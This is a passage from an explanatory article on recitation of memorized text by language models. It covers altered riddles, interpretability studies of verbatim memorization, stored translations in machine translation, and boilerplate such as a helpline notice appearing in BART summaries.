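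The comparison with people needs some care because the researchers excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, so no stored answer could get in the way. People who do have a stored answer can make the same kind of mistake. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points to the Moses illusion, in which people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. It compares this with an old riddle in which a boy's father has just died and a surgeon cannot operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given that answer even when the question stated that the mother had died.

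Another way to test the role of wording is to reword a familiar problem without changing its logic. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) did this with classic probability paradoxes. The models were nearly perfect on the well-known versions, apart from Simpson's paradox, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average when the wording changed. Some of the stronger models identified the original problem despite the new wording, which can lead to errors. In the original Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant should switch doors, but in the study's version the contestant should stay, so a model that relies on the resemblance gets it wrong.

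*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) extends the altered-riddle test to ordinary schoolwork. It uses 158 pairs of Chinese text problems, and the two problems in each pair differ in one small but crucial condition. The paper concludes that leading models recite solution patterns on these problems. Most are at elementary school level, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the errors.

### Does reasoning first help?

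Fascendini and colleagues did not turn on any model's reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps could help by letting the model restate the changed detail in its own words and by putting new text between the familiar question and the answer.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence from 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles, with numbers or conditions changed so that the stock solution no longer fitted. Models that were close to perfect on the originals did far worse on these. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of the altered puzzles, compared with 29.5% for GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study treats as another pair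 of reasoning and non-reasoning models, solved 58.4% and 48.3%.

The gap can't be attributed entirely to reasoning, because each pair consists of two different models. A cleaner test would switch reasoning on and off in a single model. o3 still failed on 60 of the 149 puzzles, so having a reasoning stage did not prevent it from giving stock solutions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the altered riddles suggests that some newer models are much better at noticing the change.

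### Inside the network

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) then transform each token's hidden state separately. Researchers can replace a hidden state with one from another text and see whether the output changes.

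In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested which parts of a prompt trigger a memorized passage. They trained two copies of a partly trained Pythia model further on the same data, but one copy also saw a set of new passages many times. The other copy served as a control. They then prompted the copy that had seen the new passages with the opening of one it had memorized, and replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with hidden states from random text. If a memorized token still appeared no matter which state they replaced, it did not depend on the opening.

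Many tokens in the recited passage did not depend on the opening that triggered it, and the proportion that depended on it fell as the passage went on. The Stanford AI Lab blog post illustrates this with the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which says that Mr and Mrs Dursley were "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The word "thank" depends on the name "Dursley", but "much" depends only on "thank" and "very", which the model has just written, so general knowledge of English helps to complete the recitation.

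The tokens that did depend on the opening mostly relied on hidden states in the middle layers, which represent something more abstract than exact words, so a prompt can trigger the passage without matching it exactly. The model still wrote "perfectly normal, thank you very much" when the prompt called the couple Mr and Mrs Weasley, or called them Mr and Mrs Slytherin and moved them from number four to number twenty-one. As in the library example, other features of the sentence outweighed the changed details. Counting matching words is too crude because another name from the same books apparently works almost as well as the right one.

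Part of a recitation is ordinary language modelling. The control model had never seen the passages, yet it correctly predicted about a quarter of their memorized tokens. For the rest, Huang and colleagues copied hidden states from the memorizing model into the control. This could make the control produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. At most layers, more than half of the successful copies still worked when the control used its own attention or MLP weights for the next step of the computation. So the two models use largely the same machinery to process a memorized passage, and no single hidden state contains the whole passage.

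That would also explain why, in the same study, later, better-trained versions of a model memorized longer stretches of the inserted passages, and why ordinary prose was usually easier to memorize than the same tokens in random order. A model that is good at English has less to store because it can already predict the more predictable words.

Templates are an extreme case of this. Huang and colleagues examined passages that were rare in Pythia 6.9B's training data but that the model seemed to have memorized. They found that 54% were templates. The prompt usually supplied the words for the slots, so the model could complete the passages from the pattern, as with the bakery pages.

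Starting a recitation seems harder than continuing one. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connected components that produce a given behaviour. The circuits that start a memorized passage could also continue it, but those that only continue it could not start it. They also found that the mechanisms that prevent recitation worked across different kinds of text, while those that trigger it depended more on context. This fits the finding about "thank" and "much", since the first token depends on specific support from the input, while later tokens can be predicted from the text already recited.

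*Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes a disagreement among researchers about where in the network recitation happens. Stoehr and colleagues (2024) found that memorized passages produce larger training adjustments in the lower layers, which process the text first, and linked memorization to one attention head there. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers while preserving the model's general performance.

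*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) suggests that both could be right. It hypothesizes that the early layers find the memorized content and the later layers turn it into output. Random noise severely disrupted the early layers' processing of memorized text, and the later layers partly reversed the disruption. The probability of the correct token jumped in the later layers for both memorized and ordinary text, so the jump is probably a general step in producing output.

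This reconciliation does not explain why Menta and colleagues found that switching off attention in the late layers damaged ordinary writing less than recitation. If those layers do the same job for all text, the damage should be equal. *Guess or Recall?* instead proposes that attention plays different roles in different forms of memorization, so studies that pool these forms get conflicting answers.

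Newer work gives more weight to the lower layers. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that models learn memorized text largely there, and more in the MLPs than elsewhere, although the memory is spread across the whole network. In layers 0 to 3, training data kept affecting recited passages until the end of training. But its effect on another group of memorized passages, which depend less on duplicates, faded in the second half. The lasting effect on recited passages fits with how boilerplate is constantly reinforced when a model trains on a shuffled web collection.

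Attention also contributes to recitation. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), which tested two Pythia models and GPT-2 XL, reports that removing redundant attention heads suppresses recitation. But this doesn't show that the heads store the text. They may only carry information from the familiar opening to the point where the model needs it.

We learn little from this work about prompts that resemble a kind of document without quoting one. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) comes closest. It compares the hidden states of a model's responses with hidden states from its training documents, and finds that different opening cues make the responses resemble different sources. The cue "Answer" produced short answer lines and shifted the responses towards short question-and-answer texts. The cue "Problem" shifted them towards texts about how to reason, but the model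 solved only 6.3% of problems at the first attempt with this cue. One response took the form of a worked solution, restating the task, adding the heading "Fine-grained rationale" and listing steps, but never calculated the answer.

A similar process could explain why academic sentences lead into licence notices. It could also explain the helpline notice in the chess summary, if the article in some way resembled pages where such notices usually appear. But the experiments that trace recitation inside a network mostly start from a passage's own opening or a close rewording of it, and the chess article contains neither. It is still unknown what makes a model produce the first word of a notice that its input neither quotes nor mentions.

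## What happens in machine translation?

Recitation is easier to recognize in translation than in free writing, because the source determines most of what the output should contain. The training data also pairs each source sentence with its translation, so researchers can check whether a model has stored a translation and how much of the source the model needs to reproduce it.

### A test for stored translations

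Raunak and Menezes were, to their knowledge, the first to run such a test. They trained an English–German system on 48.2 million sentence pairs, mostly from the web. They counted a pair as memorized if the model, using greedy decoding, reproduced the training translation exactly when given the full source sentence and also when given only the first 75% of it or less.

The Peru sentence has six words, and the first four (67%) were enough. The error began in the training data, where the German for "Spanish Courses" was missing, and the model carried it over to similar sentences:

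| English source | German output |
|---|---|
| Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses (the training sentence) | Warum in Peru studieren? |
| Why study in Peru? University Courses | Warum in Peru studieren? |
| Why study in Peru? Summer Courses | Warum in Peru studieren? |
| You study in Peru? Spanish Courses | Sie studieren in Peru? Spanischkurse |
| Advanced study in Peru? Spanish Courses | Weiterbildung in Peru? Spanischkurse |

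The last two rows show that the model could translate "Spanish Courses". It did so once the opening no longer matched the stored sentence.

A stored translation can also add words. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) gives an example in which the Polish source had so far mentioned only a team representing Trinidad and Tobago, but the model already wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". The full sentence went on to mention football, so the translation was right, but it would presumably be wrong for a sentence about the handball team.

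Raunak and Menezes sampled training sentences by how many times each appeared in the data and repeated the test for three other translation directions. The Turkish system had only 182,000 training pairs, so very few of its sentences appeared more than once.

| Copies in training data | English to German | Russian to English | English to Russian | Turkish to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17% (174 of 100,000) | 0.53% (527 of 100,000) | 0.56% (558 of 100,000) | 0.28% (278 of 100,000) |
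| 2 | 0.32% (317 of 100,000) | 1.20% (822 of 68,480) | 0.56% (381 of 68,480) | 11.4% (19 of 166) |
| 3 | 0.32% (17 of 5,381) | 0.41% (33 of 7,969) | 0.19% (15 of 7,969) | 3 of 26 |
| 4 | 0.27% (5 of 1,885) | 0.05% (1 of 2,094) | 0.05% (1 of 2,094) | 4 of 15 |
| 5 | 0.72% (7 of 976) | 0.14% (1 of 711) | 0.42% (3 of 711) | 1 of 13 |

The paper concludes that memorization generally increases with repetition. For English to German, the rise from one copy to two is clear. The figure for five copies is based on seven sentences, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.5%. In the two Russian systems, the rate was lower at three copies than at one, and from English to Russian a second copy made no difference. Too few sentences had more than five copies to test, so these results don't cover the heavily repeated text that GPT-Neo memorized most often.

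The model memorized 520 of the 208,242 English–German sentences, or 0.25%. If the rate for single copies held for all 48.2 million pairs, the model would have memorized about 84,000.

Most of the memorized pairs had templated sources and poor translations. Raunak and Menezes scored them with COMET-QE, a model that estimates the quality of a translation by comparing it with the source instead of a human translation. From English to Russian, memorized pairs averaged 10.8, while all sampled pairs averaged 51.7. The gap was much smaller from English to German (51.6 against 54.8), and memorized sentences with two copies scored slightly above average. The worst translations were those the model could produce from very little of the source. Pairs that met a threshold of 20% of the source averaged close to zero, compared with 54.0 for a threshold of 60%.

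### Changing a word, and a simple repair

To test how often a model gives a memorized translation for similar inputs, Raunak and Menezes replaced one source word at a time with another that fitted the sentence. For memorized English–German sentences with one copy, the output stayed exactly the same in 43% of trials when they changed a word after the opening that triggers the translation, 18% when they changed a word within the opening, and 12% when they changed the first word. For sentences with two copies, the corresponding figures were 63%, 12% and 5%.

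The first of these figures is less striking than it looks. The test selects sentences whose translation stays the same when their last words are removed, yet replacing a word in that position changed the output more than half the time. The end of the sentence evidently does affect the translation, and an unexpected word there affects it more than a missing one. It would also help to know how often the same replacements leave an ordinary translation unchanged, but the study doesn't make that comparison.

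Because the first word matters so much, Raunak and Menezes tried putting an exclamation mark in front of the source. The model had translated "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy" as the memorized "Viktor Emanuel II.", which omits Italy. Given "! Victor Emmanuel II of Italy", it wrote "! Viktor Emanuel II von Italien", and deleting the mark left a complete translation. The procedure accepts a new output only if it differs from the old one and begins with the added symbol.

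This produced new translations for 339 of the 520 memorized sentences and raised their average COMET-QE score from 54.6 to 84.0. The exclamation mark was the best of five symbols tested, so its success rate is probably slightly inflated. It may also work less well in other languages. In Russian-to-English translation, changing the first word of a memorized sentence that had one copy left the output unchanged in 49% of trials.

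The researchers then trained the model briefly on the 339 repaired translations, mixed with about 10,000 ordinary pairs. Without any added symbol, the score on the repaired sentences rose to 68.9, which was about half the gain from adding the exclamation mark. General quality did not suffer, as the model's BLEU score on a standard test rose from 32.9 to 33.5. BLEU measures how many runs of up to four words a translation shares with a human one. But the researchers measured the improvement on the same sentences they had trained on, so the result doesn't show whether the model also became less likely to recite other stored translations.

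Some memorized translations appear in several systems, presumably because their developers collect much of the same web text. In October 2022, Raunak and Menezes took sentences that their own model had memorized, changed the endings by hand and entered them into two public services. Google Translate rendered "Madam President, Commissioner, ladies and CEOs" as "Frau Präsidentin, Herr Kommissar, meine Damen und Herren", which ends with "ladies and gentlemen". Microsoft's Bing Translator translated "For further questions our team is happy to be educated" as the usual German formula saying that the team is happy to help. The researchers offered these examples as proof that the error can carry over to other systems, but did not measure how often it does.

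### When the model has nothing to fall back on

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) also added a word to the start of memorized sentences. The results were much worse, with translations often losing all connection with the source.

The researchers trained ten German–English models on random subsets of a small collection of 160,000 sentence pairs. They used counterfactual memorization to pick the 100 most memorized sentences, and picked another 100 at random. They then added each of 30 common words, one at a time, to the start of every sentence and translated the result. They counted a new translation as a hallucination if it had almost nothing in common with the original translation and the original had been reasonably close to the reference.

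At least one added word caused a hallucination in 51 of the 100 memorized sentences but in only one of the random ones. Hallucinations occurred in 14% of all 3,000 trials with memorized sentences. The gap depends on how the researchers scored memorization. The counts were 51 and 1 with a measure of shared characters, 42 and 2 with BLEU, and 8 and 4 when they counted only exact matches.

An extra symbol at the start repaired translations in one study and ruined them in the other, most likely because the two studies selected different sentences and used very different amounts of data. The counterfactual measure selects unusual text, such as a German sentence that repeats "mjam" (roughly "yum") four times. In both studies the added symbol may have stopped the model from reciting, but the model trained on 48 million pairs could translate "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy" from general knowledge of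 the two languages. A model trained on 160,000 pairs may have had no way to translate its strangest sentences except by reciting. Neither study tested this explanation.

### One translation paired with many sources

Raunak and colleagues also tested how a model comes to produce a memorized sentence for a source it has never seen. This is the closest experiment to the helpline notice, where nothing in the input quotes the recited text. They added 21,000 wrong translation pairs to the training data, about 12% of the total, and varied whether the source or the translation was repeated.

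One version of the experiment paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 unrelated German ones. The model then translated 21 German sentences that were not in its training data. It hallucinated on nine, and eight of those outputs were exact copies of translations in the training data. For example, it translated a remark about avoiding an unpleasant situation in future as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this".

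Another model's training data included 21,000 wrong pairs in which no sentence occurred twice. That model hallucinated on seven of the 21 German sentences but never copied a training sentence. A third model's training data included 21 complete wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times. It learned all 21 wrong translations perfectly, yet it scored as well on the regular test as a model trained without any wrong pairs.

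Misplaced text therefore depends on how many different sources a translation appears with, as well as how often it appears. If a translation always follows the same source, the model learns to write it after that source, but if the source keeps changing, the translation becomes more likely after any source, like "opens at" in the bakery template. Boilerplate could easily end up in such pairs when software matches web pages in two languages, since a cookie notice or a newsletter footer appears beside many different texts.

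The experiment has some limits. The unseen German sentences came from the same collection as the German half of the wrong pairs, while most of the training data came from elsewhere. The model may have learned to output one of the 21 sentences for that kind of text, much as academic prose led to licence notices. Its BLEU score on ordinary test sentences fell only from 33.7 to 33.3. The effect was weaker from English to German, where the model copied a training sentence in two of 21 cases.

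### Religious prophecies from Google Translate

The best-known public examples come from 2018, when users discovered that Google Translate turned nonsense into religious text. Motherboard reported that typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori produced a warning that the "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and that Jesus would soon return. Repetitions of "ag", translated from Somali, produced phrases about cubits and the "sons of Gershon".

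Users blamed demons, or suspected that Google had trained the system on private messages, which the company denied. Motherboard also considered pranks by employees or by users who submit corrections. Alexander Rush, a Harvard computer scientist, thought Google's quality filters would probably catch such pranks. He pointed to the neural method that Google had adopted a few years earlier. A neural system learns to produce fluent text whatever it receives, so a very unusual input can produce a fluent but unrelated sentence. Sean Colbath, who worked on machine translation at BBN Technologies, added that Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have relatively little translated text. If Google had used the Bible to fill the gap, the system might be reproducing part of its training data.

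Google declined to tell Motherboard whether it had trained on religious texts, but Macduff Hughes, the head of Google Translate, confirmed that it had in The Verge's *Google's head of translation on fighting bias in language* (2019). He explained that when the input is gibberish, the model tends to output something common in the target-language half of its training data. For some languages, the first translated material Google found was the Bible. He said a system trained on legal documents would have produced legalese.

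Later evidence about web text makes this plausible. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) describes an audit of web pages in 498 languages that found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 languages and of material from Jehovah's Witnesses in 37. The Maori example can't come from the Bible because it mentions the Doomsday Clock, which dates from 1947. It reads more like a modern sermon or religious magazine, so the Jehovah's Witnesses material may be relevant.

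Nobody outside Google could test these explanations on the system itself. Motherboard found that several of the Somali outputs resembled particular verses, such as Exodus 27:18 and Numbers 3:18, but resemblance is weaker evidence of recitation than a long exact match, because some outputs may have been new sentences in a biblical style. Hughes's account is consistent with the experiment on wrong pairs, in which models gave stock answers to unfamiliar sources, and with the high rates of recitation from unprompted language models. A string of "dog" in the wrong language gives a translation system almost no information, so its prior determines most of the output.

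Google said in 2019 that it was working on the problem. The blogger Alex reports in *Translategate* (2025) that "ooga booga", entered as Somali, still produced strange English years later, but does not trace the output to any training text.

### Do smaller models inherit stored translations?

Developers often train a small, fast translation model to imitate a larger one, usually with the method described in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They first train the large model, the teacher, on human translations. The teacher then translates all the source sentences in its training data, and the small model, the student, trains on those translations instead of the human ones.

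Raunak and colleagues had already found signs that training a student on a teacher's translations can add misplaced sentences to the training data, even though the student never sees the original targets unless the teacher reproduces them. Their automatic detector looked for translations that recurred with several different sources and were among the least similar to their source in meaning. It flagged 41 pairs in the original small collection, and 120 when a model trained on that collection translated the sources again. When the teacher was the model with 21 repeated translations, the detector flagged 688, so a student would have trained on many more misplaced sentences than the original data contained.

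Dankers and Raunak trained students in five translation directions, including English–German both ways. They compared each student with its teacher and with a baseline model of the student's size trained directly on the human translations. On average, the teachers exactly reproduced only 18.4% of the human translations, so the students could have been trained on only that share of them.

Students still reproduced 3.4% more of the human translations than the baselines did. Among the translations each model reproduced, the share that passed the 75% test was 57% higher for students than for baselines, and highest for teachers. Distilled models therefore memorize less than their teachers, but more than small models trained the ordinary way.

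Students also memorized their teachers' own wording, which made up 59% of the translations they had memorized. One student received only "Electrical industry in Dominican" and completed the German with "Republik AmarillasLatinas.net". The website's name came later in the full source and probably ended many page titles on that site. The teacher did not add the name when given the same shortened source, so the student had memorized a template that its teacher had not.

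Dankers and Raunak found the increase surprising and did not establish its cause. The Peru example suggests one possibility. A teacher that gives the same German for "Spanish Courses", "University Courses" and "Summer Courses" creates several training pairs with different sources and one translation. The same pattern produced misplaced sentences in the experiment on wrong pairs. The student would then learn the mistake from more examples than the teacher did.

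Student models rarely reproduced the teacher's low-confidence translations, and they often did better than both the teacher and the baseline on badly translated training sentences. But they output the same few words over and over 31% more often than baselines on average, with no increase when translating from Polish to English. They also gave the same translation to five or more different sources 13.8% more often than baselines.

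As a remedy, Dankers and Raunak briefly trained each teacher on 500,000 of its best examples before it translated for the student. These were pairs of more than five tokens on which the teacher was confident and nearly matched the human translation. The students then produced 59% fewer looping outputs, and their translation quality hardly changed. Memorization fell by 24% on average, but the results varied so much between translation directions that the size of this benefit is uncertain.

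### General language models

All these experiments used systems built only for translation. A general language model learns from running text in many languages and translates on request. If its training data includes both a book and a published translation of it, the model could in principle recognize the source and recite the translation.

Recognition works surprisingly well across languages. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, took passages from 20 English novels and had Microsoft's translation software put them into six languages in which those books had never appeared, among them Yoruba, Tahitian and Malagasy. OpenAI's GPT-4o could not have seen these translations in training, but it named the right book and author for 69.4% of them. Recalling a detail was much harder. When the researchers hid a character's name, GPT-4o supplied it far less often:

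| Passages shown to GPT-4o | Named the book and author | Supplied a hidden name |
|---|---|---|
| English originals | 92.3% | 38.6% |
| Published translations | 83.4% | 19.7% |
| New translations | 69.4% | 6.3% |

Accuracy was close to zero on books published in 2024, so guessing can't explain the results. But much of the recognition depends on names. Across all the models, average accuracy on the new translations fell from 36.5% to 6.7% when the researchers hid the character's name in each passage. A model that sees the name Alice in a Yoruba passage doesn't need to remember any sentence of *Alice in Wonderland* to name the book. The study shows that a passage in one language can trigger recall of what a model learned in another, but the researchers didn't ask for translations, so it can't show whether a model would recite one.

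For *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to translate ten passages from each of two works by the ancient Greek physician Galen. *On Mixtures* has two recent English translations, while *On the Composition of Drugs According to Kinds* had never been translated into English. If the models relied on memorized translations, they should have done much better on the first work.

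The models did translate *On Mixtures*, which had a published translation, better than the drug book, which had none. Specialists who did not know which model had written each translation scored *On Mixtures* 95.2 out of 100 on average and the drug book 79.9. Most of the difference came from a few passages full of rare names for minerals and plants. Without the three hardest passages, the drug book's average was 93.1, so the models translated ordinary Galenic prose almost equally well with and without a published translation to recall.

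Zainaldin and colleagues think the word choice partly supports recall. BLEU scores for the drug book were 49% lower than for *On Mixtures*, and still 47% lower after they removed the three hardest passages. The translations of *On Mixtures* thus shared more phrases with the published versions than differences in quality would explain. However, the comparison was uneven because the researchers had two published translations of *On Mixtures* but only one of the drug book, written by a team member. A second reference gives a translation more chances to match, so it raises BLEU even if the model has memorized nothing. When compared with each published version separately, the *On Mixtures* translations scored between 13 and 36, while the researchers would expect more than 50 from word-for-word recitation.

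The paper's main argument against recall as the only explanation is that the models made more errors in the drug book where the vocabulary was harder. The correlation between a passage's share of rare words and its quality score was −0.97, or −0.71 without the two most extreme passages. Rare vocabulary explains why the models failed on parts of the drug book, but this is little evidence about *On Mixtures*, where stored translations could still have helped. The high scores on the easier drug passages are better evidence, because the models had no published English version of those passages to recite.

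Even those scores can't rule out that the model recited single phrases or sentences from *On Mixtures*. A more direct test would be to change a detail in the Greek, such as the organ Galen is discussing, and check whether the English changes with it. A model that relied on a published version might restore the original organ, as Google Translate restored the gentlemen in 2022.

Apparently no one has published a figure for how often current general models make this kind of mistake when they translate. Dankers and Raunak did not test student models that learn from large language models, and the rates from the 75% test come from specialized systems trained for research. Raunak and Menezes suggest adapting that test for models whose training data is secret by comparing a model's translation of a shortened sentence with its translation of the full one, though they had not yet established how well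 this works.

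## What happens in summarization?

A translation is usually about as long as its source, but a summary has no natural length. If the software requires a longer summary than the input can fill, the model has to add something, sometimes boilerplate from its training data.

### The helpline notice

The chess summary with the suicide helpline was one of about 12,000. In *Hallucinations about "Suicide Prevention Line"??*, the user who posted it explains that the source texts came from GPT-3.5 and that almost all the summaries contained the same notice, which gives the Samaritans' British phone number and then an American one. The summarizer was bart-large-cnn, a version of BART fine-tuned on news from CNN and the Daily Mail. It is still popular, with about 1.3 million downloads listed on Hugging Face's *bart-large-cnn* page.

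A summary of advice on medicines for elderly patients contained the notice nearly word for word, followed by several garbled versions with different phone numbers and web addresses. In another case, a user entered a greeting from a robot. The model repeated the greeting in various forms, then added a Daily Mail email address and an announcement that the best responses would appear in a weekly quiz.

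The minimum length is a more likely cause than the two possibilities people in the thread asked about, that BART had trouble with text from GPT-3.5 or that someone had poisoned its training data. The first user's code required at least 250 tokens, and someone reported in a post that contact information began to appear when the minimum was much longer.

### How a minimum length brings out boilerplate

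A model ends a text by writing a special end token. To enforce a minimum length, the software sets the probability of that token to zero until the summary is long enough. The probability of every other token y then rises to

p′(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(end))

Suppose that after the last useful sentence the model gives the end token a probability of 0.95, the first word of the helpline notice 0.02, and every other word 0.01 or less. Without a minimum length, the summary almost certainly stops there. A minimum length rules out the end token, so the probability of the notice's first word rises to 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, and no other word gets more than 0.2. The first user had also turned off random sampling, so the software looked for the most probable continuation. In this example it would add the notice every time, even though the model gave the notice's first word only a 2% chance. That would explain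 why thousands of unrelated texts ended the same way.

The posted summaries fit this explanation. The chess summary stops following its source after 66 words, and the medicines summary after 53. *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers* (Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2022) reports that human-written summaries in the CNN and Daily Mail data average 52 words. The model therefore switched to other material at about the length where a typical training summary ends.

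The garbling may come from a rule, common in summarization software, that stops a model from writing the same three-token sequence twice. In the medicines summary, a later version of the notice begins "For confidential. support", where the stray full stop breaks up a phrase the model had already used.

At its default settings, the same model rarely adds content that its source doesn't support. Marfurt and Henderson (2022), in *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, examined its summaries of 250 CNN and Daily Mail articles and found that the articles did not support 57 of about 15,700 words (0.4%), spread across 23 summaries. Elsewhere in its output they found whole sentences unrelated to the article, which they attribute to how the training data was collected. The model was typically uncertain about the first token of an unsupported segment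 and confident about the rest, which fits the finding that a recitation is harder to start than to continue.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the 12,000 texts were also a different kind of writing from the news articles. Summarizing the same texts again without the long minimum would test that effect, but nobody in the thread reports having done so.

### When the input is empty or unfamiliar

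Boilerplate can also appear when there is nothing to summarize. An online archive at the University of Texas shows automatic summaries of scanned documents. The software extracted no text from *MAHLER THEATRE POSTER COLOR*, and the summary reads "CNN.com will feature iReporter photos in a weekly Travel Snapshots gallery", followed by part of an invitation to visit the site. A second scan, *MAHLER THEATRE POSTER*, yielded only "8 a" and has the same summary. The model that wrote these summaries had evidently trained on CNN pages. With almost no input, its prior determined the output, as with the strings of "dog" in Google Translate.

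Salkar and colleagues studied less extreme cases. They fine-tuned BART, T5 and Pegasus on five datasets each and looked for runs of at least four words that appeared in more than one summary. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, 96% of BART's summaries contained such a run, compared with 69% of human-written summaries. Some repetition is normal in news, so the relevant figure is the excess over the human rate.

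BART's summaries were also about twice as long as the human ones, which gave them more chances to repeat something. But when the researchers capped the summaries at 50 tokens, the estimate of BART's extra repetition fell only from 1.79 to 1.60 on a logarithmic scale, so length explains only a small part of the repetition.

The clearest examples came from models summarizing kinds of text they weren't trained on. A BART model trained to summarize scientific papers wrote "this paper reports the results of an investigation" in 143 of 11,490 news summaries, including one about a convicted killer. That exact phrase occurs in only two of the 203,037 papers in its training data, although parts of it are more common. A Pegasus model trained on BBC news summarized a Reddit post about business writing classes with a sentence that began "In our series of letters from African journalists".

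Some repeated phrases did not occur in the fine-tuning data. For example, "click here for all the latest transfer news" appeared in 73 summaries by a Pegasus model. Salkar and colleagues suggest that such phrases may come from pre-training, the general training before fine-tuning. Some may also be altered copies of phrases in the fine-tuning data. The researchers could not find a phrase beginning "In our series of letters from African-American journalists", but an exact search would miss the original if the model had added "American".

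### Articles or reference summaries?

The model bart-large-cnn was fine-tuned to reproduce human-written highlights, which serve as reference summaries, from just over 300,000 articles. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the helpline notice occurs in this data, or where. The location matters because the article is only an input, and the loss is computed only on the reference summary. A few hundred summaries containing the notice would therefore directly train the model to write it, even though thousands of articles ending with it would not.

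Similar material gets into reference summaries. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, searched for links to other stories, leftover web code, placeholder text and uninformative passages. They found them in 0.47% of the CNN and Daily Mail training summaries (about 1,350) and 4.19% of the test summaries. One summary about the footballer Michael Carrick ends with a link to a story about a Christmas party. In Newsroom, a dataset collected from 38 news outlets, the rate was about 3.2%.

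The Daily Mail email address and the CNN photo gallery leave little doubt that this kind of text comes from news pages. The claim that bart-large-cnn learned the helpline notice from reference summaries is still an inference. It could also have learned the notice in pre-training, when, according to Hugging Face, BART learned to restore damaged text. The fine-tuning dataset is public, so searching it for the Samaritans' phone number would settle part of the question.

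A summarizer might also memorize the articles it is trained on. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models the openings of 10,000 inputs from their fine-tuning data, then used a plagiarism detector to compare the output with the remaining parts of the training inputs.

| Task | Outputs that matched a training input, including paraphrases | Word-for-word matches |
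|---|---|---|
| Summarization (BART, CNN and Daily Mail) | 20.7% | 1.3% |
| Medical dialogue | 19.6% | 0.1% |
| Answering questions in the model's own words | 0.3% | 0% |
| Answering questions with words from a text | 0.1% | 0% |
| Translation | 0% | 0% |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 0% | 0% |

Zeng and colleagues suggest that summarization and dialogue lead to more memorization because the model has to use more of the input. In a separate test with T5, the memorization rate for summarization rose with model size, while the rates for question answering and judging reviews stayed low.

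The 20.7% probably overstates how much the summarizer memorized. News articles tend to repeat their main points, so a summary of an article's opening can paraphrase a later part that the model has never seen. Fine-tuning also accounts for only some of the matches. When the researchers tested T5 on a different news dataset, the rate was 14.0% before fine-tuning and 22.3% after it.

The zeros partly result from how the test works. A translation is in a different language from the training inputs, and a verdict on a review is only a word or two, so neither could match them. The 0% for translation therefore doesn't conflict with the results of Raunak and Menezes, who compared the output with stored translations.

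Exact copying of articles was rare, even when the prompt was an article's real opening. This makes it slightly more likely that the helpline notice came from reference summaries, but an average over 10,000 articles is weak evidence about a single, heavily repeated passage.

### Repeated wording in reference summaries

*Automatically Discarding Straplines to Improve Data Quality for Abstractive News Summarization* (Keleg, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens when repeated reference texts are removed. It uses the *New York Times* and *Time* articles in Newsroom, where many supposed summaries are straplines, the teasers under a headline. Some columns use the same strapline in every issue.

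One sentence made up 10% of the summaries written by a T5 model trained on *New York Times* articles. The researchers then removed about 22% of the training examples, using simple rules that flagged web debris, questions, clickbait and any text that occurred more than once. After training on the remaining examples, the model never gave the same summary twice.

The rules were crude, and in a hand-checked sample of *New York Times* articles, only 43% of the texts they flagged as straplines were straplines. The experiment also removed several kinds of text together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing repeats. But a sentence that makes up a tenth of the output is hard to explain without repetition in the training data.

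In *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning*, Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) looked at repeated phrases instead of whole summaries. For each test article, they calculated what share of the four-word sequences in its reference summary also occurred in the training summaries. They grouped the articles by this share and scored several models on each group with ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a summary has in common with the reference. If the reference is "The council closed the bridge" and the model writes "The council closed a bridge", each has four two-word sequences, two of which match, so the score is 0.5.

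All the models did worst on articles whose reference summaries overlapped least with the training summaries. On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, scores were up to five times higher in the group with the most overlap than in the group with the least. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, they were up to 1.5 times higher.

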